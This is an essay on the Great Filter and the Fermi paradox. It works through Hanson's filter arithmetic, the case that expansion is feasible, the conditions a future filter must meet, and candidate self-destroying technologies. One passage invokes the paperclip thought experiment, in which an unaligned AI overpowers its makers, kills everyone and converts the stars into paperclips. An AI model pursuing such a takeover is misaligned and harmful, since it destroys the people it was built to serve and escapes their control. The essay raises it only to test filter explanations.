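# Future Great Filters: which catastrophes could explain a silent sky

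## The silent sky and the Great Filter

The Great Filter is the sum of the obstacles that keep dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. The idea starts from an absence. Our galaxy alone has something like a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and astronomers have found no sign of technology around any of them, or in any other galaxy. This absence is the great silence. The puzzle it poses is the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. (Usage varies. Mills and colleagues, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), keep Fermi's name for the lack of any trace of visitors on Earth, and "Great Silence" for the failure to find signs of technology elsewhere.)

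In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson turned the puzzle into an argument about our own prospects. If nearly every path from dead matter to a spacefaring civilisation fails, one or more steps along the way must stop most of them. Our ancestors may already have passed the hard steps, in which case we have been extraordinarily lucky. Or some of the filter may still lie ahead, and we have no particular reason to expect to pass this future filter.

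### Nine steps, and nobody at the end of them

Hanson listed the steps on the path as he understood it:

1. the right star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life, like bacteria
4. complex single-celled life, whose cells have a nucleus
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
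9. a "colonisation explosion"

He did not claim that the list is complete. His last step is an expansion at close to the speed of light, first through the galaxy and then beyond it, that soon becomes too widespread for any one disaster to end. The argument depends on this expansion altering stars or galaxies enough for a distant observer to notice.

No alien civilisation has colonised the Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart, though Hanson allowed that small colonies among the asteroids could escape notice. Astronomers explain nearby stars, our galaxy and other galaxies quite well by lifeless physical processes. The Milky Way also looks so much like its neighbours that it is hard to suppose someone has left it alone as a nature reserve. Hanson concluded that no civilisation in our past light cone (all the places and times from which light, or anything slower, could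 have reached us by now) has completed step nine, except possibly in the last million years.

So at least one step must be very improbable, although for each one there is a respectable argument that it isn't. Biologists have plausible models of how reproducing molecules arose, how cells became complex and how brains grew. Technological optimists have a plausible story in which our descendants settle other stars within a million years. These accounts cannot all be right, and Hanson pointed out that the easier the past steps were, the worse our future looks. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) notes that the difficulty could be spread across several unlikely steps instead of concentrated in one. Hanson thought most of it probably lay in the biological steps.

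We can infer very little from our own existence about how hard the past steps were. Only planets that produced observers have anyone on them, so every observer finds that intelligent life arose on their own planet, whether it arises on one planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) calls it a fallacy to argue from the one planet we have examined closely that intelligent life cannot be so rare.

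### Why expansion looks feasible

The inference fails if step nine is something no civilisation could do or would want to do. Hanson argued on evolutionary grounds that some would want to. Living things have filled every niche they could reach, and it takes only a few members of a species to try a new one. When imperial China turned away from exploration, European rivals carried on. Even people absorbed in virtual worlds would want more matter and energy for their computers. Hanson added that this argument holds as long as a society stays competitive enough internally for its members to act on different views.

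He also argued from compound growth, but the minimum rate he cited is too low to support the argument. He claimed that population growth at historic rates, which he put at above 0.001% a year, would exceed the physical limits on computation in the observable universe within a million years. At exactly 0.001%, a population would grow only about 22,000-fold in that time. At 0.1% a year, it would grow by a factor with more than 400 digits, so the argument still works at a modest growth rate.

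Bostrom adds that a civilisation content to stay at home might change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter here, and that a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy. The main doubt is whether colonisation is worth the expense and risk. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out that colonisers need a motive strong enough to outweigh both, and that even a people fleeing a dying star needs only one new home. This plausibly explains why many civilisations might stay put, but it explains the silence only if practically all of them do.

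At the speed of an existing probe, New Horizons, the trip to the nearest star would take around 100,000 years. Designs exist for fusion rockets that might reach 12% of light speed and for tiny laser-driven sails that might reach 20%, but nobody has flown either. Most of the literature relies instead on replicators, probes that would land on an asteroid, mine it, build several copies of themselves and send them on. Bostrom estimates that such probes could settle the galaxy in a couple of million years at a tenth of light speed, or about twenty million at a hundredth. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that a traveller at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats self-replication as a near-term prospect for humanity. That seems optimistic, but the argument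 hardly depends on the date, because even a delay of a hundred thousand years is negligible compared with the age of the Earth.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most detailed engineering case in *Eternity in six hours*, where they ask what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. They consider only technology that known physics permits and that either copies something in nature or automates a task people can already do.

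Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that launch rock into space, where factories turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the mining. They assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as useful power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, each batch takes five years to process, and half the planet is usable. Because mining keeps accelerating, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four. The collectors would form a Dyson swarm, a cloud around the Sun that captures much of its output.

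The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so that a probe has to carry only the fuel it needs to stop. The payload is a 30-gram replicator. This mass is an educated guess, by analogy with the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds an oak. Stopping is the expensive part. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the speed the probe must shed, c the speed of light, I the specific impulse (a measure of how much push the fuel gives), m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after it. Since the ratio of masses sits inside a logarithm, the fuel bill climbs steeply with speed. A fission rocket that brings the replicator to rest from half the speed of light starts at about 31 tonnes; from 80% of light speed it would start at 32 million tonnes.

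Armstrong and Sandberg match each type of rocket to a speed. Fission probes at 50% of light speed could reach 116 million galaxies, and launching two to each would use half an hour of the swarm's power. Fusion probes at 80% could reach 762 million galaxies using six hours of power, the six hours in the paper's title. Antimatter probes at 99% could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, but dust is so dangerous at that speed that each galaxy would need forty probes.

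The paper describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. If there were ten times as many large dust grains between the galaxies, travel beyond our local group of galaxies would become problematic. The assumption of a 30-gram replicator seems at least as doubtful, but the conclusion depends less on it. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative design from 1980, the launches would take between roughly 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy. The basic puzzle only requires that a civilization could settle the Milky Way, which is far less demanding.

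Running the calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us, and the absence of such probes also needs explaining. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million.

### Whether anyone would notice

Expansion could be feasible without being visible to us, but Hanson thought we would see it, because natural systems are rarely arranged as colonists would like. Dumping nuclear waste into a star would change its spectrum, and orbiting solar collectors would change its brightness and colour. More advanced colonists might enclose stars completely or dismantle them. We would miss all this only if the most useful structures looked just like nature or were invisible.

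Armstrong and Sandberg are less sure. Hanson expected competition among colonists to select for the fastest and greediest, but that requires many generations of short hops from star to star. If probes fly straight to their destinations, two or three generations cover everything, which leaves little opportunity for selection. A civilisation that wanted to stay hidden could enclose a single star on reaching the Milky Way and use its energy to send probes discreetly to all the others. They judge that taking the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) uses this kind of quiet spread to answer the Fermi paradox, while *The Search for Technosignatures* objects that hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes in our own neighbourhood. Quiet expansion can explain the silent sky only if nearly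 all civilisations stay quiet, since a single conspicuous one would undermine the explanation.

The silent sky requires less of a filter to the extent that expansion is impossible, slow or invisible. If no probe can leave its home system, it is unsurprising that none has reached Earth. If probes can leave but change nothing we could see, the galaxy may be full of civilizations that have expanded without our noticing.

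### Measuring the filter in powers of ten

We can estimate the size of the filter from the number of stars. Suppose there are N stars, each with a chance p of giving rise to an expansion we would have noticed by now. The expected number of such expansions is Np. We see none, so Np is probably not much more than one, and p is probably not much more than 1/N.

Hanson's appendix refines this, because we see distant places as they were long ago, when life there had had less time. The expected number of expansions that should have reached us is at least

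∫₀ᵀ 4πt² F(T − t) dt

Here T is the age of the universe less a million years, t is the time light takes to reach us from a given distance, and 4πt² is the area of the sphere at that distance. F(T − t) is the chance, per unit of volume, that an expansion began there early enough for a front moving at nearly light speed to have reached us. We see nothing, which is strong evidence that the integral is not much above one. Hanson calculated that each star therefore has a chance of about 1 in 10²² of starting such an expansion.

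Chances of this kind are easier to handle as powers of ten, because the chances of passing successive steps multiply while their powers of ten add. A step that one candidate in a hundred passes contributes two powers, so eleven such steps make a filter of 22 powers. Hanson used this illustration in 1998, with nine biological steps, one step for getting the right planet around the right star, and one for humanity neither destroying itself nor permanently banning colonisation. If the filter is spread evenly across these steps, two of its 22 powers are still ahead of us, and our chance of getting through is one in a hundred.

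In a 2010 blog post, *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson made a more general version of this calculation. With 10²⁰ stars in view, the filter spans at least 20 powers of ten. If a tenth of those, or two powers of ten, are still to come, our chance of visible expansion is at best about 1 in 100. In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, he counts about 10²⁴ planets instead. A tenth of 24 is 2.4, and 10 to the power 2.4 is about 250, so the chance drops to about 1 in 250.

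The result of the same sum depends heavily on reach. If nothing crosses between galaxies, and we could not recognise engineering in other galaxies, only the stars of the Milky Way count.

| Starting points counted | Number | Powers of ten | Our chance if a tenth lies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 11 | 1 in 13 |
| Stars in the 2.6 million galaxies within reach at half light speed over two billion years, taking each to be like ours | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 17.4 | 1 in 55 |
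| Stars, Hanson in 2010 | 10²⁰ | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Stars, Hanson in 1998 | 10²² | 22 | 1 in 160 |
| Planets, Hanson's later figure | 10²⁴ | 24 | 1 in 250 |

Our chance of spreading visibly through space depends much more on the share of the filter still ahead than on the number of starting points. From the first row to the last, the number of starting points grows ten-trillionfold, but our chance falls only by a factor of about twenty. With 10²⁰ stars, our chance is one in ten billion if half the filter is ahead, and one in ten if a twentieth is. For even odds, no more than about 1.5% of the filter can be ahead. So someone who believes that nine tenths of the filter is behind us must still conclude that we will almost certainly never spread visibly through space.

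### A filter is not the same as a catastrophe

A civilisation can survive without spreading visibly. Hanson argued in 2010 that if a tenth of the filter is ahead of us, then either we have poor odds of surviving long enough to choose whether to spread, or we are more than 99% likely to keep stopping every would-be coloniser forever. In the second case, people could still live long and contented lives.

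Conversely, an existential catastrophe need not be a Great Filter. It is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, whether or not anything survives to expand into space. One example is the takeover of an unaligned AI, a system that can overpower its makers and pursues goals they did not intend. In the standard thought experiment, its only goal is to make paperclips, so it kills everyone and converts the planets, and then the stars, into paperclips. Humanity would be gone, but the AI would still expand visibly through space. If this were the usual fate of civilisations, Hanson observed, "we'd see the paperclips out there".

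To explain the silent sky, a catastrophe would have to permanently stop nearly all civilisations before they spread through space, without leaving anything we should already have seen. A strong case that something may kill us does not by itself show that it meets these conditions.

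## What a future filter must do

A future filter must stop nearly every civilisation, strike before it spreads to other stars, be permanent, and leave nothing we should have seen. Each condition excludes some disasters that are still good reasons to worry. How strict the conditions are depends on unknown quantities, such as how many civilisations have reached our stage and how long it takes to get from there to the stars.

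### Near-universality

Suppose that a million civilisations have reached our stage, near enough and early enough that we would have noticed any that went on to expand. If each has the same independent chance s of doing so, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − s)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺˢ

where N is the million. For an empty sky to have even a 5% chance, s can be at most about 3 in a million, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A filter that stopped 99% of civilisations would be nowhere near enough. It would let about 10,000 through, and the chance of an empty sky would be a decimal with more than 4,300 zeros after the point.

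The condition is looser if fewer civilisations got this far.

| Civilisations that reached our stage | Highest survival rate that leaves a 5% chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion |

If only ten civilisations reached our stage, an empty sky is unremarkable even if each had a one in four chance of getting through. But then the steps before our stage must account for nearly all of the Great Filter. Anyone who thinks a large part of the filter is ahead of us must therefore accept one of the lower rows of the table.

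This is why Bostrom rejects asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as filters. They strike at random, so some civilisations would escape by luck and could go on to colonise the universe. If a disaster strikes on average n times in a given period, the chance of getting through that period without one is e⁻ⁿ. For this chance to be as low as 3 in a million, n has to be nearly 13. Suppose a civilisation needs a million years to get from our stage to the start of its expansion, the longest that Hanson allows. Impacts bad enough to end it would then have to come about every 79,000 years on average. The impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs was 65 million years ago. If the civilisation needs only a thousand years, the impacts would have to come about every 79 years.

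Some natural disasters are less local than this. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes hazards that might set back life across a large part of a galaxy, such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from exploding or merging stars). Civilisations in that region would fail together, so luck would not save a few of them. This is an exception to Bostrom's argument, but only within one galaxy. Bursts in different galaxies are unconnected, so if we would notice expansion from millions of galaxies, explaining the silence would still require millions of separate disasters.

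The blogger Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to climate change in *Don’t fear the Filter* (2014). In a passage quoted on the EA Forum's Great Filter topic page, he allows that global warming might destroy 900 million of every billion civilisations, but argues that we would have met some of the remaining 100 million. He offers no model of how often warming is fatal, though one is hardly necessary. Planets presumably differ in how much fuel they have and how sharply their climates respond, and their inhabitants differ in how well they cooperate. With so much variation, it is very hard to believe that fewer than one civilisation in 300,000 would survive.

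One reply is that hazards such as nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change might together meet the condition even if each fails it alone. If a civilisation faces six independent hazards and has a one in ten chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all is one in a million. Among a million such civilisations, there is a 37% chance that none survives and the sky is empty. The combination has to be quite severe, though. If half of all civilisations survive each hazard, it takes about twenty hazards to reduce survival to one in a million.

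The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the hazards are independent. Civilisations that survive a nuclear arms race are probably more cautious than average, or better at cooperating, and the same qualities should help them with engineered disease. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred is careful enough to survive each of the six hazards 90% of the time, while the others survive each about 9% of the time. The average survival rate for each hazard is still about one in ten, but about 5,300 civilisations in every million now survive all six, and practically all of them are careful. A series of partial hazards makes a strong filter only if the most careful civilisations are almost as exposed as everyone else.

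A modest hazard could still be a small part of the filter. A hazard that destroys nine civilisations in ten accounts for one power of ten. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a devastating war or ecological disaster. Even that would account for only six of his 22 powers of ten. So Alexander's argument shows only that climate change cannot be most of a large future filter.

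Bostrom thinks the most likely candidates are technological discoveries. There might be some technology that virtually every advanced civilisation eventually discovers, and whose discovery almost always leads to disaster. This would explain a silent sky better than asteroid impacts because it doesn't rely on luck. Physics is the same everywhere, so a discovery that is easy to make and very hard to survive would be so for every civilisation. Bostrom does not name such a technology, and his argument shows only what kind of thing to look for.

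### Before dispersal

A disaster that can destroy a civilisation on one planet may be harmless to the same civilisation a few thousand years later, once its expansion is what Hanson calls "lasting". If an old colony died out after that, its neighbours would soon try to resettle it.

The protection grows very quickly with the number of settlements. If a disaster has a 90% chance of destroying any one settlement, and settlements fail independently, it destroys all of ten settlements 35% of the time, but all of a hundred only about once in 38,000 times. Each settlement must be able to survive on its own. A base on Mars that needs spare parts from Earth would fail soon after Earth did.

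How late a disaster could strike and still act as a filter depends on the disaster. Hanson reasoned that a devastating war would probably have to come before people had dispersed across the solar system, unless the weapons could destroy the Sun. An ecological collapse would have to come before people could do without their biological inheritance, for instance by moving to machine intelligence. A threat that travels with the colonists could strike later, because spreading out may not make people safer if every settlement runs the same faulty software or obeys the same government.

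A moderate risk becomes a near-certainty if it lasts long enough, so the time a filter has to act matters greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wilman and colleagues cite, puts the chance that humanity is destroyed in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the chance of survival would fall to 3 in a million after about 7,000 years. If civilisations disperse within a thousand years of reaching our stage, the risk would have to be about 72% per century to reduce their chance of survival to the same level.

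The case for a future filter is considerably stronger if space settlement is slow. Bostrom expects self-replicating probes within decades, centuries or millennia, a range that includes both fast and slow settlement. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan to dismantle Mercury requires automation that doesn't exist yet. But if something like it is feasible soon after our stage, hazards that build up slowly have too little time to prevent settlement, and a filter must be both early and severe.

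### Permanence

A collapse that delays a civilisation by only a few thousand years does not help to explain the silent sky. Bostrom points out that there are planets billions of years older than ours. Their inhabitants could have failed a thousand times before succeeding and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. The fall of Rome was therefore not a filter, and nor would the fall of every civilisation now on Earth be one if others replaced them.

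Hanson extends this reasoning from the collapse of a civilisation to the extinction of a species. His argument distinguishes two kinds of step, which *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?* (Hanson 2020) names. A try-try step can be attempted until it succeeds. If a useful combination of mutations fails to appear this year, it is about as likely to appear next year. Life or a civilisation passes or fails a try-once step once and for all. For example, a star system either has the right ingredients when it forms or never does, and a technical standard that could have gone several ways may be impossible to change after everyone has adopted it.

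If a series of try-try steps is completed within a time limit, even the hardest steps must have happened quickly. Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the attempt almost always fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock each take about 0.24 hours on average, and about 0.24 hours are left over.

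In *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that a disaster that killed most multicellular life would delay visible expansion but not prevent it. If life on Earth passed several hard try-try steps, the gaps between them should be about as long as the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Hanson puts at 1.5 billion years. A hard step is therefore unlikely to have fallen within the last half billion years, when animals became visible in the fossil record and their brains grew fairly steadily. The hard achievements, including sexual reproduction and complex cells, would survive the disaster, and life would have ample time to produce animals, large brains and another civilisation.

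*Our Likely Future Filter* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years, and judges that a full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough to stop a new civilisation from arising in that time. Killing all life is harder still. Earth has gone so long without a natural event of that kind that one is very unlikely in the next million years.

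The choice between his two figures matters more than he suggests. Half a billion years may still be plenty of time for evolution, but if the gaps between hard steps are about that long, a hard step could easily have occurred since the first animals. That weakens the reason for thinking that evolution has nothing difficult left to repeat. In 1998 Hanson himself estimated gaps of about 0.3 billion years. He counted the amniote egg, which let animals colonise the land, as a probable hard step, and language capacity in mammals as a possible one. On that account, a disaster that killed every mammal might undo a step that Earth would be very lucky to pass again.

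There are other reasons to doubt that a technological species would evolve again, even if clever animals survived. Hanson's 1998 paper reports that many biologists think tool use on anything like the human scale has evolved only once and may have been an accident. Wilman and colleagues also mention a family of theories in which toolmaking is a temporary adaptation that disappears when it is no longer useful.

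A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias argues that a second civilisation might be unable to get from wood to nuclear power, because we have used up the oil and metals that were easiest to reach. Another reader replies that it could industrialise on hydropower, using iron and aluminium, which are too abundant in the Earth's crust to run out. Neither gives figures. The shortage seems most serious for survivors trying to rebuild within a few thousand years, since new deposits could form over the tens or hundreds of millions of years in which a new species might evolve.

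A more general problem with the recovery argument is that the next civilisation may meet the same fate as the last. The successor to a civilisation destroyed by an asteroid will probably avoid that fate, but if a technology destroys practically every civilisation that discovers it, the successor will probably discover it too. Recovery gives a planet more attempts. If there are k attempts, each with a small chance s of success, the planet's chance of ever producing a visible expansion is about ks.

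The effect of recovery depends on whether the disaster leaves survivors. Humans appeared about 65 million years after the dinosaurs died out. If each replacement for a lost species takes that long, half a billion years allows fewer than eight attempts, and 1.5 billion allows 23. A filter would have to be about eight or 23 times as strict to compensate, which is roughly one power of ten. But if human survivors can rebuild in 10,000 years, half a billion years allows 50,000 attempts. To keep the planet's total chance of success at 3 in a million, the chance on each attempt could be no more than about 6 in 100 billion. The recovery argument is therefore very strong against disasters that leave survivors, but much weaker against a recurring hazard that kills everyone.

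Permanence also explains why Hanson expects a future filter to be a try-once step. If people survived and could keep trying to leave the solar system, their chance of success over half a billion years would stay below 3 in a million only if the task took around 170 trillion years on average. An engineering problem that hard is not believable unless interstellar travel is close to impossible. So the filter must end the attempts. It might kill everyone and leave nothing able to start again, or it might leave an authority that prevents departure for as long as anyone could otherwise leave.

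### Leaving nothing we should have seen

A candidate for the filter has to explain why the universe looks empty, so any conspicuous traces it would leave count against it. The EA Forum topic page gives this as the second test, after near-universality. If a common disaster left large, lasting traces, we should see them, but we don't.

To explain a silent sky, a catastrophe must end a civilisation without leaving behind anything that expands through space. The main candidate this rules out is unaligned AI, at least where, like the paperclip maker, it outlives its makers and expands. A disease that kills everyone and dies out with its hosts is a much better explanation. This can seem backwards, because a more powerful disaster is usually a better explanation for why a civilisation has vanished.

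Whether we should have seen something depends on how bright it is, how long it lasts and how carefully anyone has looked. Duration is easy to underrate. Suppose a million civilisations in our galaxy died at times spread evenly over the last five billion years. The number of ruins visible at any moment would be

(number of civilisations) × (time each stays visible) ÷ (5 billion years)

If ruins stay visible for a thousand years, the expected number of visible ruins is 0.2, so we would probably see none even with perfect telescopes. If they stay visible for ten million years, the expected number is about 2,000. A catastrophe that leaves only faint or brief traces therefore remains a candidate.

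The traces a future filter leaves may make it testable. A filter that left no trace would fit everything we have observed and are ever likely to observe, so we could probably never test it. If a candidate would leave polluted air or abandoned machines that present telescopes would miss, better telescopes could find them, and a failed search would make the candidate less likely.

Wilman and colleagues suggest another test, which compares signs of life with signs of technology. If the filter lies a little ahead of our stage, planets with life should be common at every stage up to ours, while signs of technology should stop at the filter. Signs of technology like Earth's are hard to detect from a distance and have not lasted long, so the closer the filter is to our stage, the more signs of life we should find for each sign of technology. Finding many living planets and no technology would not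 settle the question, because an early filter between simple life and intelligence would produce much the same result.

### Precautions that others have already tried

Hanson thought that knowing a filter was coming might at least improve our chances of avoiding it. He suggested protecting ecosystems even if that somewhat slowed economic growth, being especially careful with physics experiments that might destroy the world, and giving more priority to sealed habitats like Biosphere 2, where a few people might survive a great disaster.

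In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, the existential risk writer Carl Shulman argued that this hope is mostly misplaced. He begins with a story from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In Damascus, a man meets Death, who looks surprised and says they have an appointment the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment was in Aleppo.

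Shulman's argument has the same structure. If most of the filter lies ahead, almost no civilisation at our stage reaches the stars, so almost no civilisation adopts a strategy that works. Our adopting a strategy is then strong evidence that it will fail. To expect it to succeed, we would need to think it excellent and also be very confident that hardly any other civilisation does anything as good. He allows that our strategy might be that rare if some bizarre fluke made it possible. Awareness of the Great Filter would not be such a fluke, because many civilisations should be able to notice an empty sky.

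A short calculation shows how strong the argument is. Let a be the fraction of civilisations that adopt a strategy at least as good as ours, w the fraction of those that get through, and s the survival rate for all civilisations. Survivors who used such a strategy cannot outnumber survivors as a whole, so

a × w ≤ s, and therefore w ≤ s/a

If s is 3 in a million and one civilisation in a hundred builds refuges like the ones Hanson proposed, at most 3 in 10,000 of the builders get through the filter. A strategy can give even odds of getting through only if no more than 6 civilisations in a million do anything as effective. We have no way of knowing that we are so unusual, and adding odd details to a common plan wouldn't help, because the limit applies to all equally effective strategies combined.

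So if there is a severe future filter, the central inference is sound. It also implies that any catastrophe acting as the filter must be either very hard to foresee or very hard to avoid even with warning. Suppose that one civilisation in ten recognised the dangers of nuclear war and took serious precautions. For nuclear war to be the filter, those precautions would have to fail at least 99,997 times in 100,000.

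But recognising a danger is easier than acting on it. Perhaps a third of civilisations understand what is about to kill them, and only a handful agree on a demanding remedy. The limit on w would then be strict for awareness and loose for the remedy. Shulman's argument is strongest against easy precautions that any sensible society would take, and weakest against those that require extraordinary cooperation. The EA Forum page recommends prioritising strategies that we expect to be very uncommon. That seems right, although a strategy can also be uncommon because it is a bad idea.

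The comparison with Death in Damascus is misleading in one respect, because a precaution against a filter may help. The man gains nothing by running, since Death already knows where he will go. Shulman accepts that a strategy could improve our chances and still leave us almost certain to fail. If our chances were one in a million, a tenfold improvement would raise them only to one in 100,000.

The argument also assumes that the filter is ahead, which nobody can be sure of. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a near-universal future filter, and that if there isn't one, a precaution would raise humanity's chance of reaching the stars from 60% to 90%. Overall, the precaution raises that chance from about 30% to about 45%. This gain makes the precaution well worth taking, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that there is no such filter.

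## The case for technologies that destroy their makers

As Bostrom argued, a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and hardly any survives would explain the silence without relying on luck. The timing would also fit a future filter, because a civilisation can destroy itself with technology only once it has reached roughly our stage, whereas asteroids threaten a planet throughout its history. A civilisation also probably gains that power before it can live anywhere else.

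Bostrom's list of existential risks includes nuclear war, environmental disaster, genetically engineered disease, weapons based on advanced nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), and high-energy physics experiments. He names them without analysing them, and some meet the four conditions much better than others.

### Nuclear war and ecological collapse

A large nuclear war would kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and then many more through hunger, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Bostrom is considering arsenals much larger than today's, which a future arms race might produce. Such a war could happen before a civilization spreads to other stars, since the rockets that carry warheads are closely related to the first rockets that reached orbit. The war would also be hard to see from another star, because most of the smoke and fallout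 would be gone within decades.

Nuclear war does much worse on near-universality. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts only two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Many people know roughly how to design a bomb, but very few can build and deliver enough of them. If war breaks out at random, the risk would have to be about 1.3% a year, or about 0.6% for each leader, to cut the chance of surviving a thousand years to 3 in a million. That risk is believable for a few tense decades, but practically every civilisation would have to face it for a thousand years. Some planets presumably unite under one government before anyone builds a bomb. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes war as a disaster of "too little coordination", which a world government might prevent.

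Ecological collapse happens more slowly. A growing industrial society can, faster than it can adapt, change its climate, exhaust its soils or kill off the species its farming depends on. Any society that industrialises runs some risk of this before it settles other planets. But the damage builds up visibly over decades, so a careful society has time to change course. The collapse is also partly self-limiting, because most pollution stops when industry does.

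Both disasters would probably leave survivors. A collapse that killed billions could still leave millions alive, and it would be a filter only if their descendants could never recover.

### Rebuilding without easy fossil fuels

We have used up much of the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, which is the best reason to think that survivors of a catastrophe could never recover. If nobody can industrialise without these fuels, the damage from a war or an ecological collapse could be permanent even if many people survive.

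From the mid-sixteenth century, Britain's growing population needed more land for both food and firewood, and coal eased the competition between them. A hectare of coppice (woodland cut back regularly so that it regrows) yields about as much heat in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Replacing a million tonnes of coal a year would therefore take a manageable 100,000 to 200,000 hectares, but replacing the nearly 300 million tonnes that Britain mined in 1913 would take 30 to 60 million hectares, more land than Britain has.

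In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell concluded, as the philosopher William MacAskill read him, that reindustrialising would be difficult. When MacAskill commented on the essay in 2022, he knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery. Much of the difficulty is producing enough heat. According to an extract published as *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, mirrors can concentrate enough sunlight to raise steam, but they struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace and depend on a sunny climate. Heavy industry more or less has to burn something, but charcoal and gas made from wood are possible substitutes for fossil fuels.

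Hydropower could take over from wood as industry grew. Dammed water can drive machinery directly and later turn generators, and electricity can heat furnaces hot enough to work iron. Iron wires conduct poorly but would do until people learned to make aluminium, which could then replace copper. The early stages look hardest, because a small iron industry running on charcoal would have to produce the first generators.

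A slow recovery would only delay expansion, so these disasters are filters only if, on nearly every planet, a society without easy coal cannot industrialise. Planets presumably differ in how much coal they have, and some civilisations would collapse before burning much of it. A fuel shortage may well lower the odds of recovery, but it is therefore unlikely to make nuclear war or ecological collapse a large filter.

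### Engineered disease and the number of people who could start it

Because a contagious disease spreads without an army to deliver it, many more people could become able to end a civilisation. Nuclear weapons have given very few people that ability, but Sotos argues that biotechnology could give it to thousands or even millions.

He also argues that virtually every civilisation will develop biotechnology. Evolution requires passing information from one generation to the next, and no process does this perfectly. The errors cause disease, so an intelligent species that wants to survive will learn to correct them. The same knowledge that lets it repair living things can also be used to harm them. By then, medicine and public health will probably have produced a large, crowded and mobile population on a single planet, where disease spreads easily. A civilisation could refuse the technology,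 but only by giving up its medical benefits. This is a good argument for the first half of Bostrom's proposal, that practically every civilisation makes the discovery.

For the second half, that the discovery is almost always fatal, Sotos offers a model with two parameters. E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) with the means to end civilisation. P is the probability that any one of them will do so in a given year, whether by intention or by mistake. The model assumes that actors behave independently and that the first attempt always succeeds. The chance that a civilisation is still going after y years is then

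(1 − P)ᴱʸ ≈ e⁻ᴱᴾʸ

The mean lifetime is about 1/(EP), and the median, the time by which half of all civilisations have ended, is about 0.7/(EP).

If 10,000 actors each have a one in a million chance per year of ending their civilisation, EP is 0.01, the mean lifetime is 100 years and the median is 69. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so we would expect no survivors even if every star in the visible universe had such a civilisation. The chance falls so quickly because it halves with each median lifetime. Sotos points out that after 80 median lifetimes it is about one in 10²⁴, or roughly one survivor for all the stars in the visible universe.

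The danger would grow faster still if more people acquired the means each year. When E grows at a rate r, Sotos shows that a civilisation accumulates y years' worth of risk in only

ln(1 + ry)/r years

With E fixed at 10,000, the chance of survival falls to 3 in a million after about 1,270 years. If E grows by 2% a year, it falls that far after 164 years, when there would be about 264,000 actors. To show how quickly E might rise, Sotos counted the people who published papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 of them had written five or more, though he accepts that far fewer were actually engineering organisms. On these figures, almost no civilisation would last two centuries after the technology became widespread, and few would have self-sufficient settlements on other planets by then.

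The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured P, the chance per year that any one actor destroys its civilisation. If P were one in a billion instead of one in a million for each of the 10,000 actors, civilisations would last 100,000 years on average, and 99% would survive the first thousand years.

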